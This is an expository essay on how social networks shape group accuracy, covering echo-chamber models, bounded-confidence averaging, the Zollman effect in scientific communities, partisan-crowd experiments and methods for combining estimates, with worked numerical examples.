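People who never see a score can most easily judge a neighbour by whether that neighbour agrees with them. This test has some logic. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that a claim is true. They think a new acquaintance is equally likely to be a good source, who is right 90 per cent of the time, or a useless one, who is right half the time. The chance that the acquaintance is a good source rises from 50 to 60 per cent if they say the claim is true, and drops to 34 per cent if they say it is false.

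Someone who keeps only the sources that agree with them will tend to lose the ones who could have corrected a mistake. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated agents that cared only about being accurate but had little information for judging their sources. A common strategy for gauging a source's accuracy polarized the agents, and so did communicating through a network. Each worsened the other's effect, increasingly so in larger networks. So a group can split into camps even if nobody is trying to defend a side.

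### Copying the neighbour or replacing the tie

The simplest models of this process treat beliefs as labels, such as a choice of party, with no distance between them. In the adaptive voter model, a person who disagrees with a neighbour either adopts the neighbour's opinion or finds a new neighbour. Timpanaro (2025), in *Emergence of echo chambers in a noisy adaptive voter model*, gives a version that, without its random changes of opinion, works like this:

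1. Pick a person at random, and then one of that person's ties at random.
2. If the two people agree, do nothing.
3. If they disagree, then with probability φ the person drops the tie and forms a new one with a random person who shares their opinion.
4. Otherwise, the person copies the neighbour's opinion.

Both responses end the disagreement between these two people, but they affect the rest of the network differently. Suppose that everyone has k ties and disagreement has become rare, so the person has one neighbour who disagrees and k − 1 who agree. Replacing the tie removes one disagreement. Copying the neighbour removes it too, but creates k − 1 new disagreements with the person's former allies, a net increase of k − 2. The expected change in the number of ties between people who disagree is therefore

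(1 − φ)(k − 2) − φ

which is zero when φ = (k − 2)/(k − 1). The review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) gives the same threshold for two opinions in a large network. With four ties each, it is two-thirds. If people replace the tie in more than two-thirds of their disagreements, ties between the camps die out and the network splits in two. If they do so less often, copying keeps creating new disagreements until, in a finite network, one opinion happens to take over. With ten ties each, the threshold rises to eight-ninths, because a person who changes their mind now disagrees with more of their old neighbours.

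Holme and Newman (2006) first reported a transition of this kind in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions*, using a slightly different rule. In their model, a randomly chosen person moves one of their ties to someone of the same opinion with probability φ, whether or not the old neighbour disagreed. Otherwise the person adopts a random neighbour's opinion. They simulated 3,200 people with an average of four ties each and 320 opinions, so about ten people held each opinion at the start. A run settles once no tie joins two people who disagree. Holme and Newman call this the "consensus state", which is confusing because the population can still contain hundreds of camps that disagree with one another.

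When people only replace ties (φ = 1), the final camps are the original holders of each opinion, with about ten people in each. When people only copy (φ = 0), one opinion takes over the main connected part of the network, which includes about 98 per cent of the population in a random network of this density. In a very large population, the outcome changes abruptly at a φ of about 0.458, and a camp with a sizeable share of the people forms only below that value. Splitting up is also much faster than agreeing, because the number of updates per person grows with the logarithm of the population when people only replace ties, but in proportion to the population when they only copy.

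These rules work the same way whichever opinion is true, so the agreement they produce is not evidence of accuracy. If nobody replaces ties and everyone has the same number of them, an opinion's chance of taking over equals its initial share of the population. Suppose 60 people in 100 start with the right answer. A majority vote at the start would certainly be right, but if they copy one another until they all agree, they will agree on the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. If the network splits before many people have changed their minds, the 60–40 division remains and a later vote would still be right, but people in the smaller group would have no ties left to anyone who could correct them.

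People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to their neighbours. Timpanaro added this to the model by letting people switch opinions at random. Someone who switches soon starts replacing ties to their old camp with ties to the other, which reconnects the two. The network no longer splits completely, but if people replace ties often enough, it still forms communities with a clear majority opinion in each. In another version, when someone changes opinion, their neighbours may cut ties with them. Echo chambers then form at a lower rewiring rate, and having more ties seems to encourage them, whereas in the first version it helps to prevent them.

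The starting network made no lasting difference in Timpanaro's simulations, because people eventually replaced all the original ties. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, found much the same with a different rule, under which each agent reconnects in every round to the five others whose stated opinions are closest to its own original position. The original positions came from Reddit comments on gun control and abortion. Echo chambers formed regardless of the starting network and of whether the agents followed a formula or were language models. If people behave like this, rearranging their ties once will not have a lasting effect, because they will rebuild the same camps.

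### Ignoring answers that are too far away

Numerical answers can be close to one another or far apart, and a person may listen to a slightly different answer while dismissing a very different one. Bounded-confidence models build in this habit. In the version by the philosopher Rainer Hegselmann and the mathematician Ulrich Krause,

a person's next answer = the average of all current answers within a distance ε of their own

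As in the DeGroot model, people average their own answer with the answers they hear, but here the weights change as the answers do. Two people stop influencing each other when their answers drift too far apart and start again if their answers come back within range.

Suppose the truth is 50 and six people answer 20, 30, 40, 60, 70 and 80. If ε is 15, nobody ever hears from anyone on the other side of 50, and the two sides settle at 30 and 70. The outcome is less obvious when ε is larger.

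| Round | Answers if ε = 24 | Answers if ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20, 30, 40, 60, 70, 80 | 20, 30, 40, 60, 70, 80 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 37.5, 62.5, 70, 70 | 30, 30, 37.5, 62.5, 70, 70 |
| 2 | 32.5 (three people), 67.5 (three people) | 32.5, 32.5, 40, 60, 67.5, 67.5 |
| 3 | No change | 35, 35, 41.3, 58.8, 65, 65 |
| 4 | No change | 42.5, 42.5, 50, 50, 57.5, 57.5 |
| 5 | No change | 50 (everyone) |

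At first, only the people at 40 and 60 hear the other side. In round 1, their own sides pull them apart to 37.5 and 62.5, a gap of 25. If the limit is 24, they then ignore each other and the split becomes permanent, but if it is 25, they keep listening and gradually draw the others toward the middle. The group's accuracy therefore depends on whether its two most moderate members stay in contact.

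Averaging can't move anyone outside the range of the initial answers, so the bounded confidence model can explain why separate camps last but not why views become more extreme. Starnini and colleagues accordingly classify it as a model of fragmentation and treat polarization separately.

A group can sometimes pool its information even when its members prefer people who agree with them. Raoufi, Hamann and Romanczuk (2024), in *Messengers*, simulated mobile agents that tried to estimate the average of a signal spread across an area. The agents moved to reduce their disagreement with those nearby. When they could communicate far enough to form one connected network, moving this way brought them together at the average. When the range was shorter, they got stuck in clusters with different estimates. Stubborn agents, or messengers, helped restore agreement by carrying their opinions from one cluster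 to another without updating them on the way. The group still needed enough ordinary agents to use the information the messengers brought.

### Disagreement without collective error

When the six people settle at 30 and 70, their overall mean is still 50, the correct answer, so a pollster who averaged their answers would get it right despite the echo chambers. But each person is wrong by 20, which matters if they have to act on their own beliefs, for example when deciding how much insurance to buy. If all six listen to one another equally, they all settle at 50, which leaves the mean unchanged but makes each person right.

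The mean starts on the truth, so by the diversity prediction theorem, the members' average squared error of 467 comes entirely from the diversity of their estimates. Differences within each side account for 67 of this, and the difference between the sides accounts for 400. People who listen only to their own side can remove the 67 but not the 400, while full mixing removes both.

Full mixing worked well because the two sides were wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions. If all six had read the same misleading article, and it had raised each first answer by 20, those answers would be 40, 50, 60, 80, 90 and 100.

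| | Final answers | Overall mean | Average distance from truth | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared bias, first answers | 20 to 80 | 50 | 20 | 467 |
| No shared bias, sides separate | 30 and 70 | 50 | 20 | 400 |
| No shared bias, full mixing | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared bias, first answers | 40 to 100 | 70 | 23.3 | 867 |
| Shared bias, sides separate | 50 and 90 | 70 | 20 | 800 |
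| Shared bias, full mixing | 70 | 70 | 20 | 400 |

Everyone now agrees on 70 after full mixing, which is off by 20. Mixing has made the three people on the lower side less accurate, because they would have settled on the truth if left alone. The average distance from the truth is 20 with or without mixing. Mixing still gives a lower squared error, because one error of 40 counts as much as four errors of 20. To remove the bias, the group needs information that did not come from the article, or members who can recognise that the article was wrong.

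Echo chambers and error are therefore separate problems, because a group's mean can be accurate when its members are split and badly wrong when they all agree. We cannot tell how far either of two camps is from the truth by measuring how far apart they are.

### Similar friends, or friends who became similar?

Holme and Newman observe that social networks tend to divide into like-minded communities, and ask whether people agree because they are connected (influence) or connect because they agree (selection). The two need different remedies. New ties across the divide may help if neighbours become alike by talking, but those ties may not survive if people cut ties to those who disagree.

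Snapshots of a network can't show whether people persuaded their friends or replaced them. If 60 per cent of the friendships in a town join people who agree about some issue in January, and 80 per cent do in December, either could explain the rise. Tracking the same people through the year helps, because a researcher can then see whether a belief changed while a tie lasted or a tie ended while the beliefs stayed the same. This record can still mislead, because two friends may change their minds together after watching the same news, and a friendship that seems to have ended over politics may have ended because one of the two moved away. Records of following and unfollowing on social media have the additional problem that a platform's recommendations may have brought people together.

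Experiments can separate influence from selection. When researchers assign neighbours at random, as in most of the experiments with fixed ties, any convergence beyond that in a control group must come from influence. To measure selection, they can let people choose between sources whose views and accuracy differ. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, did this with a non-political task. Participants could learn how well others did at it and what their political views were. They turned to the politically like-minded for advice even when others were more accurate, overestimated how good the like-minded were at the task, and were more influenced by them. Showing people who is accurate, which helped the scatter-plot groups so much, may therefore help less once people also know one another's politics.

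Evidence on how ties end outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *Network loss following the 2016 Presidential Election among LGBTQ+ adults* examines relationships that people lost after that election. It also cites a 2018 Pew poll in which most Democrats and most Republicans said the two parties could not agree on basic facts. But someone may break with a relative over an election because of what the vote implies about respect or safety, which is different from ignoring a colleague whose estimate seems too high. Neither this study nor the one by Marks and colleagues measures how often people respond to a disagreement by cutting the tie, the rate that determines the outcome in the adaptive voter model. The models therefore show what could happen at different rates, but not which side of the threshold real networks are on.

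### Politically uniform groups that became more accurate

In the six-person example, people who listened only to their own side gained almost nothing. The result was much better in an experiment by Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola (2019), *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*. The 1,120 participants identified as Republicans or Democrats and answered factual questions on which the parties tend to give different answers. Some were placed in networks where everyone had the same number of ties. After answering alone, they saw an average of answers from members of their own party and could revise their own. Control groups also revised their answers, but without seeing anyone else's.

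According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, people's factual beliefs became more accurate, and so did the groups' averages. The two parties also became less polarized, even though nobody had heard from the other party. This can happen because groups that move towards the truth from opposite sides also move towards each other.

Averaging with equal influence would have left each party's mean unchanged, so some people must have had more influence than others. The likely reason is that accurate people revise their answers less, as Becker had found for non-political questions. Pilgrim and Becker call this tendency for accurate members to have more influence "calibration", and contrast it with "herding", in which members whose answers are close to the group's average have more influence. Suppose that the truth is 50 and three people on the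 same side answer 20, 25 and 45, so their mean is 30. If the person at 25, who is closest to that mean, has half of the influence and the others have a quarter each, the three settle at 28.75, which is further from the truth. Whether a partisan group corrects its bias or entrenches it depends on the balance between calibration and herding.

There is also a limit to how far a group can correct itself by averaging. If the true answer is 50 and every member's first answer is below 50, the group will never reach it. A uniform group does best when its members lean the same way on average but some are close to the truth or beyond it. This is probably common for questions about figures such as unemployment rates, but it is less likely in a small group that formed because its members already agreed.

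The experiment left out much of what people fear about echo chambers. Participants did not choose whom to hear from, could not cut a tie, and exchanged numbers but no arguments. They also had a reason to be accurate, and Becker says more research is needed on groups whose members want to stir up controversy. The experiment therefore shows that hearing only from their own party does not in itself make people less accurate, but it does not test what happens when people choose those contacts themselves.

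A later pair of experiments in Argentina suggests the opposite. In *Interactive Crowdsourcing to Fact-Check Politicians*, Espina Mairal, Bustos and colleagues (2023) asked 180 supporters of the country's two main political camps to judge whether 20 statements by politicians were true or false. Ten statements came from each camp, and ten of the 20 were true. On average, participants judged about 12 correctly and accepted about three more statements from their own side's politicians than from the other side's. Some participants then discussed their disagreements with a supporter of the same camp, others with a supporter of the opposing camp, and a control group worked on an unrelated task. Finally, everyone judged the statements again.

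| | Control | Same camp | Opposing camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in accuracy, in standard deviations | 0.39 | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.58 |
| Change in bias towards own side | Not significant | Not significant | Fell by about half |

Pairs from opposing camps improved significantly more than the control group, which also improved a little by answering twice. Same-camp pairs did not improve significantly more than the control group, and a further test indicated that any difference in accuracy between these two groups was smaller than one statement in 20.

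Espina Mairal and colleagues also drew simulated crowds from the revised answers and took majority votes. Crowds from the mixed pairs got about 15 statements right, while crowds from same-camp pairs did slightly worse than before talking. The statistical tests overstate the certainty of this comparison because they treat crowds of different sizes as separate observations, even though all the crowds in each condition came from the same 60 people.

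Opposing pairs disagreed more often, so they had more to discuss. In a second, preregistered experiment with 240 people, Espina Mairal and colleagues replaced conversation with a single line stating how the majority of one camp had answered. Again, only information from the opposing camp improved accuracy relative to the control group, so the benefit does not seem to come only from longer discussions.

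The Argentine experiments differed from the American one in several ways that could explain the conflicting results. A person who estimates a number can move slightly towards a better-informed ally's estimate, but when two allies both answer "true", neither answer can correct the other. This fits Becker's suggestion that talking helps more with numbers than with yes-or-no questions. The American participants also saw an average of several people's answers, whereas those in the first Argentine experiment heard from just one person. Finally, people may be more inclined to answer out of loyalty when judging a named politician's statement than when answering a question about a statistic. None of the experiments described here varied these features one at a time, so each explanation remains a guess.

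Some observational evidence also favours mixed groups. Espina Mairal and colleagues cite a large study of Wikipedia which found that politically mixed sets of editors wrote higher-quality articles than editors with similar politics. Selection could account for some of this, since an article that attracts editors from both sides may also attract more editors, readers and scrutiny. Espina Mairal and colleagues also mention an experiment in which mixing brought no benefit in small groups.

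## When does a group learn more with fewer ties?

People's beliefs determine what evidence they see next when they search for the best of several options, but not when they estimate a number. A doctor who thinks a new drug is worse than the old one will not prescribe it, and so will learn nothing more about it. Krafft et al. (2021) therefore distinguish the problem of combining what a group's members know from the "exploration-exploitation dilemma", the choice between trying an uncertain option and using the one that currently looks best. More ties can help a group combine information and still leave it worse off if they lead everyone to stop exploring too soon.

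### How a group can abandon the better option

The philosopher Kevin Zollman describes four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). They must choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses the treatment they think is better, which is the old one for A and B and the new one for C and D.

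The new treatment is better, but both trials come out slightly against it. Each trial has a 0.4 probability of such a result if the new treatment is better and a 0.6 probability if it is worse. By Bayes's rule, each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two-thirds. D starts with a probability of 0.66, or odds of 1.94 to 1. The two results reduce the odds to 0.86 to 1, or a probability of 0.46.

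| Belief that the new treatment is better | At first | After everyone hears both results | If the four form a line (C–A–B–D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If everyone hears both results, all four beliefs fall below one half and nobody tries the new treatment again. Using the old treatment gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never correct the mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

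Zollman points out that D would have continued if D had not heard about C's result. The last column of the table shows this for a line, where people hear only from their neighbours. If D's next two results are good, B hears about them, rises to 0.59 and starts using the new treatment too. The news can then reach A and C. But one more bad result would make D give up, and someone in D's position who relied only on their own results would eventually give up two times in three.

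The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the new treatment is worse, the people using it keep collecting evidence against it until they stop.

### Zollman's simulations

Zollman's model comes from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each simulated researcher starts with a random belief between 0 and 1. In every round, the researchers use the option they think is better, see their own and their neighbours' results, and update their beliefs using Bayes's rule. A run ends in failure if everyone is using the old option, and in success if everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one is better.

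Zollman compared three networks: a cycle, in which everyone has two neighbours; a wheel, which is a cycle with one member tied to everybody; and a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone. At every group size he studied, the cycle was the most reliable and the complete network the least. The cycle was also the slowest, and the complete network the fastest.

Bala and Goyal found that an infinitely long line of people always learns the truth under mild conditions, but may fail if everyone can also see a small "royal family". To test whether the wheel does worse than the cycle because of its central member, Zollman simulated every possible network of three to six people. In the six-person networks, the best predictor of success was density, the share of possible ties that exist, and less dense networks were more reliable. Inequality in people's numbers of ties did not predict success.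 Networks also did better when fewer of a person's neighbours were tied to each other.

Bad luck spreads less widely in a sparse network. Zollman compared the complete six-person network with the most reliable one. After disappointing results from the new option, about four times as many people switched away from it in the complete network. When only one person was still using the new option, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round.

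The researchers in Zollman's model go wrong because they stop collecting evidence. They share experimental results and count each one once, so their error is not the double counting that makes repeated averaging less accurate.

### The price in time

Depending on the network, Zollman's six-person groups succeeded about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, and their successful runs took about 200 to 1,400 rounds on average. Some networks were slightly more reliable than others but took much longer to succeed.

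The trade-off is starker in a simulation of 100 people by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*

| | Complete network | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with the better option | 99.12% | 100% |
| Average rounds to agreement | 20 | 1,977 |

Whether the cycle's extra reliability is worth the wait depends on how long the choice will matter. If a tenth of the cycle's members use the worse option during its additional 1,957 rounds, the loss is the same as if the whole group used it for 196 rounds. The complete network has a 0.88 per cent chance of using the worse option forever, so its expected loss is greater only if the choice matters for over 22,000 rounds.

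### How general is the Zollman effect?

Rosenstock and colleagues call the cycle's advantage in reliability the "Zollman effect". Zollman had written that his three networks ranked in the same order for any difference in quality between the options. Rosenstock and colleagues reran his model with many more settings and found no detectable advantage for the cycle in most of them.

In the original simulations, the old option succeeded 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. Researchers tried their chosen option 1,000 times per round, and about 46 per cent of batches that size from the new option will make it look worse than the old one. If the new option succeeds 51 per cent of the time, this falls to 25 per cent, and in groups of ten the cycle's advantage was below 2 percentage points. At 52.5 per cent, about 5 per cent of batches are misleading, and the advantage disappeared.

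The advantage of sparse ties was also weaker in larger groups and when people collected more data per round. Sparse ties therefore help mainly when a small group is choosing between very similar options with little evidence. In easier conditions, they only slow learning. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network more reliable than the cycle in this model, so the advantage may persist but be too small to detect.

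One reply is that hard choices are the ones that matter, since people can pick an obviously better drug without a theory of networks. But even for hard choices, cutting ties may not be the best remedy. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to withhold data from people when data are scarce, and suggest that groups could instead demand more evidence before dropping an option, or include members who keep testing unpopular ones. In the example of the four researchers, D could hear about C's bad result and still agree to run five more trials.

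In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) focused on difficult choices. They compared the influence of network density with that of community size, the strength of initial beliefs, learning methods, and weak ties. Reducing connectivity was only one way to improve accuracy, and gains in accuracy often required a lot of resources.

Changing how people explore can reverse the effect. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman simulated people who usually choose the option with the best record but try the other one with a fixed probability. Cycles earned more than complete networks when this probability was low, but less when it was high. A group that always keeps exploring cannot abandon an option for good, so it loses less by sharing everything. Rosenstock and colleagues found that the differences between networks also shrank as the better option became easier to recognise.

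In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja (2018) changed Zollman's assumptions about how scientists interact and judge theories, and found that the effect of connectedness depended heavily on the conditions. Zollman (2025) now describes the relationship between network structure and belief as "quite complex", with a few general lessons. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) called reducing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation" in the abstract of an earlier version of their paper. In the published version, they conclude more cautiously that their results should somewhat lower confidence that the benefit of fewer ties is common in real communities. That seems fairer, because nobody knows which settings of the model resemble a real laboratory or hospital.

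The best network for scientists may also differ from the best network for the people who rely on them. In the model from *How the structure of scientific communities could impact the public uptake*, close ties among scientists made an unbiased public less likely to favour the correct theory. When the public had an affinity bias, a moderately connected scientific community worked best, because too few ties left people short of information and too many spread misleading results.

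### Sharing opinions instead of results

Most people hear colleagues' opinions more often than they see colleagues' data. Hahn, Hansen and Olsson (2020), in *Truth tracking performance of social networks*, simulated people who start undecided, consult outside sources and talk to each other, with varying degrees of trust. Across a wide range of networks, differences in connectivity and clustering (the tendency of a person's neighbours to be tied to each other) accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how well groups found the truth, and more of either made groups less accurate. That figure measures how well the two features predict a network's performance, not how large the differences in performance were.

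Extra ties may hurt a group partly by exposing people to more low-quality information. Angere and Olsson (2016) suggested this explanation, a kind of "spamming", after reproducing the harmful effect of density in a similar simulation. When the simulated people shared only information they considered highly certain, and didn't repeat it without new support, denser networks could do better. The ban on repetition addresses the double counting described earlier, so a group may be able to keep its ties if its members change what they share.

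Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson (2015), in *The kind of group you want to belong to*, used the diversity prediction theorem to ask which ties make individuals more accurate without reducing the group's diversity too much. In two experiments, groups in small-world networks, where most ties are local and a few reach across the group, did better than groups in complete networks. These were judgment tasks, so restricting ties somewhat can help even when people's beliefs do not determine what evidence they collect.

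In *An Experiment on Network Density* (2019), people guessed one after another and saw some of the earlier guesses. Later participants gained about twice as much accuracy in sparse networks as in dense ones, as one would expect if people double-count more when they see more guesses. But over all 40 positions in the sequence, density made no significant difference to accuracy.

A further experiment tested whether errors do more harm when several people see the same one. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, 600 people in groups of four estimated a room's temperature over 25 rounds, using a thermometer and one another's previous answers. In some groups, the software distorted each answer separately for every person who saw it. In others, it distorted each answer once, so several people could see the same error. The groups with shared errors spent more rounds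 clustered around a wrong value. People in these groups did not follow their peers more closely than people in the other groups did, but the errors they followed were correlated. This supports part of Zollman's explanation, that widely shared bad evidence is especially harmful, although here the thermometer kept providing correct evidence whatever people believed.

### Learning whom to observe

In the studies so far, the modeller or experimenter chose the ties. The philosophers Jeffrey Barrett, Brian Skyrms and Aydin Mohseni let simulated people build the network themselves. In each round, a person observes either nature or another person, and people repeat the choices that have worked. According to *The emergent basis of expert trust*, success in observing nature depends on a person's skill as an investigator, and success in observing another person depends on how reliably information passes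 between them.

One can picture this as drawing balls from an urn. Suppose a person is right 60 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent when copying a certain colleague. The urn starts with one ball marked "nature" and one marked "colleague". The person draws a ball, follows it, puts it back, and adds another of the same kind if the answer was right. Ignoring chance fluctuations, the number of "colleague" balls equals the number of "nature" balls raised to the power of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. When there are 10 "nature" balls, there are about 32 "colleague" balls, so the person copies the colleague 76 per cent of the time. When there are 100 "nature" balls, there are 1,000 "colleague" balls, and the person copies the colleague 91 per cent of the time.

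The person ends up with a strong tie to a good source without ever comparing track records, unlike participants in the scatter-plot experiments. But this learning takes hundreds of rounds and a clear sign of success after each one. Zollman's researchers lack such a sign, because a short run of failures looks much the same whether the treatment is bad or the patients were unlucky.

*The emergent basis of expert trust* applies a variant of the model to probability judgments that hundreds of people made about hundreds of statements. The simulated agents could not observe nature and had to rely on one another. Over repeated rounds, they increasingly deferred to the more reliable sources. The paper also compares agents that learn only from their own experience with agents that share a pool of information about reputations.

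### Taking breaks from one another

A group can also keep its ties and use them only some of the time. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested this with the travelling salesperson problem, in which people look for the shortest round trip through the cities on a map, in this case 25. People worked in groups of three and had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds to improve their routes. They earned 50 cents for each round in which they submitted the shortest route.

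In some groups, members could see each other's latest routes in every round after the first. In others, they could see them only in rounds 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, and in a third set they never saw them.

| | Constant contact | Intermittent contact | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which a group found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes tried per trial | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
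| Answers close to the shortest route | 18.5% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Chance of improving from a close answer | 2.9% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

("Close" means that 22 or 23 of the 25 legs were correct and nobody in the group had yet found the shortest route.)

Groups in constant contact often found a route close to the shortest, but then usually stopped improving. Groups in intermittent contact found the shortest route significantly more often, after adjustment for the map and people's ability. They did not find it significantly more often than people without contact, but their average route was clearly shorter than that of people without contact, and about as short as that of groups in constant contact.

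Copying explains why people with poor routes improved, but the people with the best routes also improved most in rounds when members of intermittent groups could see each other's routes. A worse route may contain a few correct legs that the best one lacks. After two rounds apart, the other members' routes were different enough to include such legs.

The advantage disappeared when people could reload their own best previous route with one click. The three kinds of group then found the shortest route in 39.1, 39.3 and 38.1 per cent of trials. People with saved routes tried fewer new ones, so they had less to learn from each other when contact resumed.

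Bernstein and colleagues attribute the benefit to alternating between working alone and learning from others. This is plausible, but members of groups with constant contact could look at each other's work in 16 rounds, and those with intermittent contact in only 5, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the timing of contact from the effect of the amount. Five consecutive rounds of contact might have worked as well as five intermittent ones, or much worse.

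### Which tasks reward more contact?

Bernstein and colleagues expect breaks to help only if exploration is both necessary and useful. In a "smooth" problem, small improvements lead steadily to the best answer, so people lose little by copying the current leader. The travelling salesperson problem is "rugged": a route can be better than all similar routes and still be far from the best. If a problem is so rugged that similar solutions are no closer in quality than dissimilar ones, borrowing part of someone else's solution will not help.

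Whether fewer ties help also depends on how people copy each other. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016) simulated groups searching for good solutions in efficient networks, where information travels quickly, and in inefficient ones. Inefficient networks did better when people copied the contact with the highest payoff, but efficient networks did better when people copied the most common solution among their contacts. A likely reason is that copying the best contact makes a group converge fast even without many ties, while waiting for a solution to become common slows convergence, so faster communication does less harm.

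Experiments with people have also had mixed results. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) had groups of 16 search for a high-scoring location on a hidden landscape, and groups with efficient networks did better. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran competitions in which data scientists looked for better statistical models, and groups with inefficient networks found better solutions. The data scientists adopted only solutions that scored higher than their own, which resembles the copy-the-best rule that favoured inefficient networks in the simulations. This may explain the different results, but the tasks differed in other ways too, so testing the explanation would require an experiment that varies only the copying rule.

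Researchers disagree partly because they measure success differently. In estimation experiments, they usually judge the average answer, but a group searching for one excellent solution can tolerate many bad attempts. In the travelling salesperson experiment, Bernstein and colleagues found that constant contact did as well as intermittent contact on average quality, but worse when they counted the best routes. A hospital that wants every doctor to make decent decisions may therefore want more contact than a laboratory looking for a single new drug. In the simulations of *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026), dense ties helped agents adjust to one another's actions in purely coordination tasks, but in negotiations they could cause agents to settle on a poor compromise too early.

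If the best option changes over time, a group needs some members who have not yet joined the consensus. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil show in *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* that when conditions change fast enough, a network with only strong ties does little better than random choice in the long run, while networks that combine strong and weak ties do better. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration:exploitation problems* tested a similar problem on 1,620 people solving a murder mystery, in which the early clues pointed to the wrong answer and later ones required everyone to change their minds. Centralized networks did well. People at the edge had few neighbours and kept thinking independently, while people in the centre could gather what they found.

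## How should answers be combined after people have influenced one another?

Someone who collects a group's answers, such as a pollster or a committee chair, often cannot control who talks to whom, but can choose when to ask and how much each answer should count. The safest first step is to have everyone write down an answer before any discussion. This takes little effort, and it is usually impossible to do later.

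### Working back to the first answers

In the DeGroot example, the manager and two assistants start at 130, 90 and 80, and the true value is 100. After one round their answers are 121, 110 and 105, and the mean has risen from 100 to 112.

A collector who arrives at this point can still recover the first answers, a, b and c, if they know the weights that the manager (first line) and the assistants gave them:

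0.8a + 0.1b + 0.1c = 121

0.5a + 0.5b = 110

0.5a + 0.5c = 105

The last two equations give b = 220 − a and c = 210 − a. Putting these into the first gives 0.6a + 43 = 121, so a is 130, b is 90 and c is 80.

The method depends on knowing the weights accurately. If the collector wrongly believes that the manager's weights are 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, the same steps give first answers of 141, 79 and 69, with a mean of 96. If the collector knows who talks to whom but not the weights, many different sets of first answers fit equally well, because there are three equations and seven unknowns.

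Information about the original answers is also lost over time. After three rounds, the three people would report 117, 117 and 116 if they rounded to whole numbers. Working back from those figures with the correct weights gives 122, 108 and 100, whose mean is 110. Once everyone has settled on 117, the collector cannot tell this group from one in which everybody said 117 at the start.

In a dynamic network, the collector would need the weights for every round, in the right order. If people choose their neighbours because of what those neighbours said, the weights also depend on the answers the collector is trying to recover.

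### When revised answers are better

First answers are worth recording, but revised answers are sometimes better. If the manager knows much more than the assistants, the revised answers will usually be more accurate. Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2020), in *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds*, analysed a model in which people move towards others' opinions but partly stick to their own first one. Social influence improved the group's average only when that average started far from the truth, and in most cases made it less accurate. Someone collecting answers rarely knows how wrong the first average is, but past questions of the same kind can show whether first or revised answers tend to be more accurate.

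With both sets of answers, researchers can also see who changed their mind. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) used this to reanalyse the Zurich experiment in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*. They measured, on a logarithmic scale, how far each student's second answer had moved from the first towards the group's. They then took the geometric mean of the first answers of the students who had moved least.

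| Question | Truth | All students | Students who resisted influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the Swiss-Italian border (km) | 734 | 302 | 714 |
| Rapes registered in 2006 | 639 | 257 | 624 |
| Assaults registered in 2006 | 9,272 | 3,685 | 6,170 |

The border question suggests why this can work. A straight line between the two ends of the border measures about 288 km, close to what many students said. Students who had thought about the border's winding shape would have had reason to give a higher answer and ignore the low ones. Selecting students by their stated confidence, which was only weakly related to resistance, did not help.

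The improvements in the table probably overstate how well the method works. The table covers only three of the six questions. On the other three, the method found no group of resisters who differed significantly from the crowd, though a second method, which looked for clusters of resisters, helped with one of them. Madirolas and de Polavieja also developed and tested their methods on the same data. The approach relies on accurate people being more stubborn. Becker, Brackbill and Centola found that they tended to be, but in some groups the less accurate members are the stubborn ones, and the method would then select the wrong people.

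### Mean, median or weights?

The best way to combine answers depends on what is wrong with them. In the table below, the correct answer is always 100. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest answers. The performance-weighted mean gives half the weight to the person with the best past record and an eighth to each of the others.

| Problem | Answers | Answer of the person with the best record | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Performance-weighted mean |
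|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed answers | 60, 80, 90, 110, 460 | 90 | 160 | 90 | 93.3 | 133.8 |
| Shared bias | 110, 120, 130, 140, 150 | 110 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 122.5 |
| Correlated errors | 80, 90, 130, 130, 130 | 130 | 112 | 130 | 116.7 | 118.8 |

The median and the trimmed mean handle skewed answers well because one wild guess can hardly move them. When there are no wild guesses, though, they are less accurate than the mean. If errors are independent and normally distributed, a large crowd needs about 57 per cent more people for its median to be as accurate as its mean.

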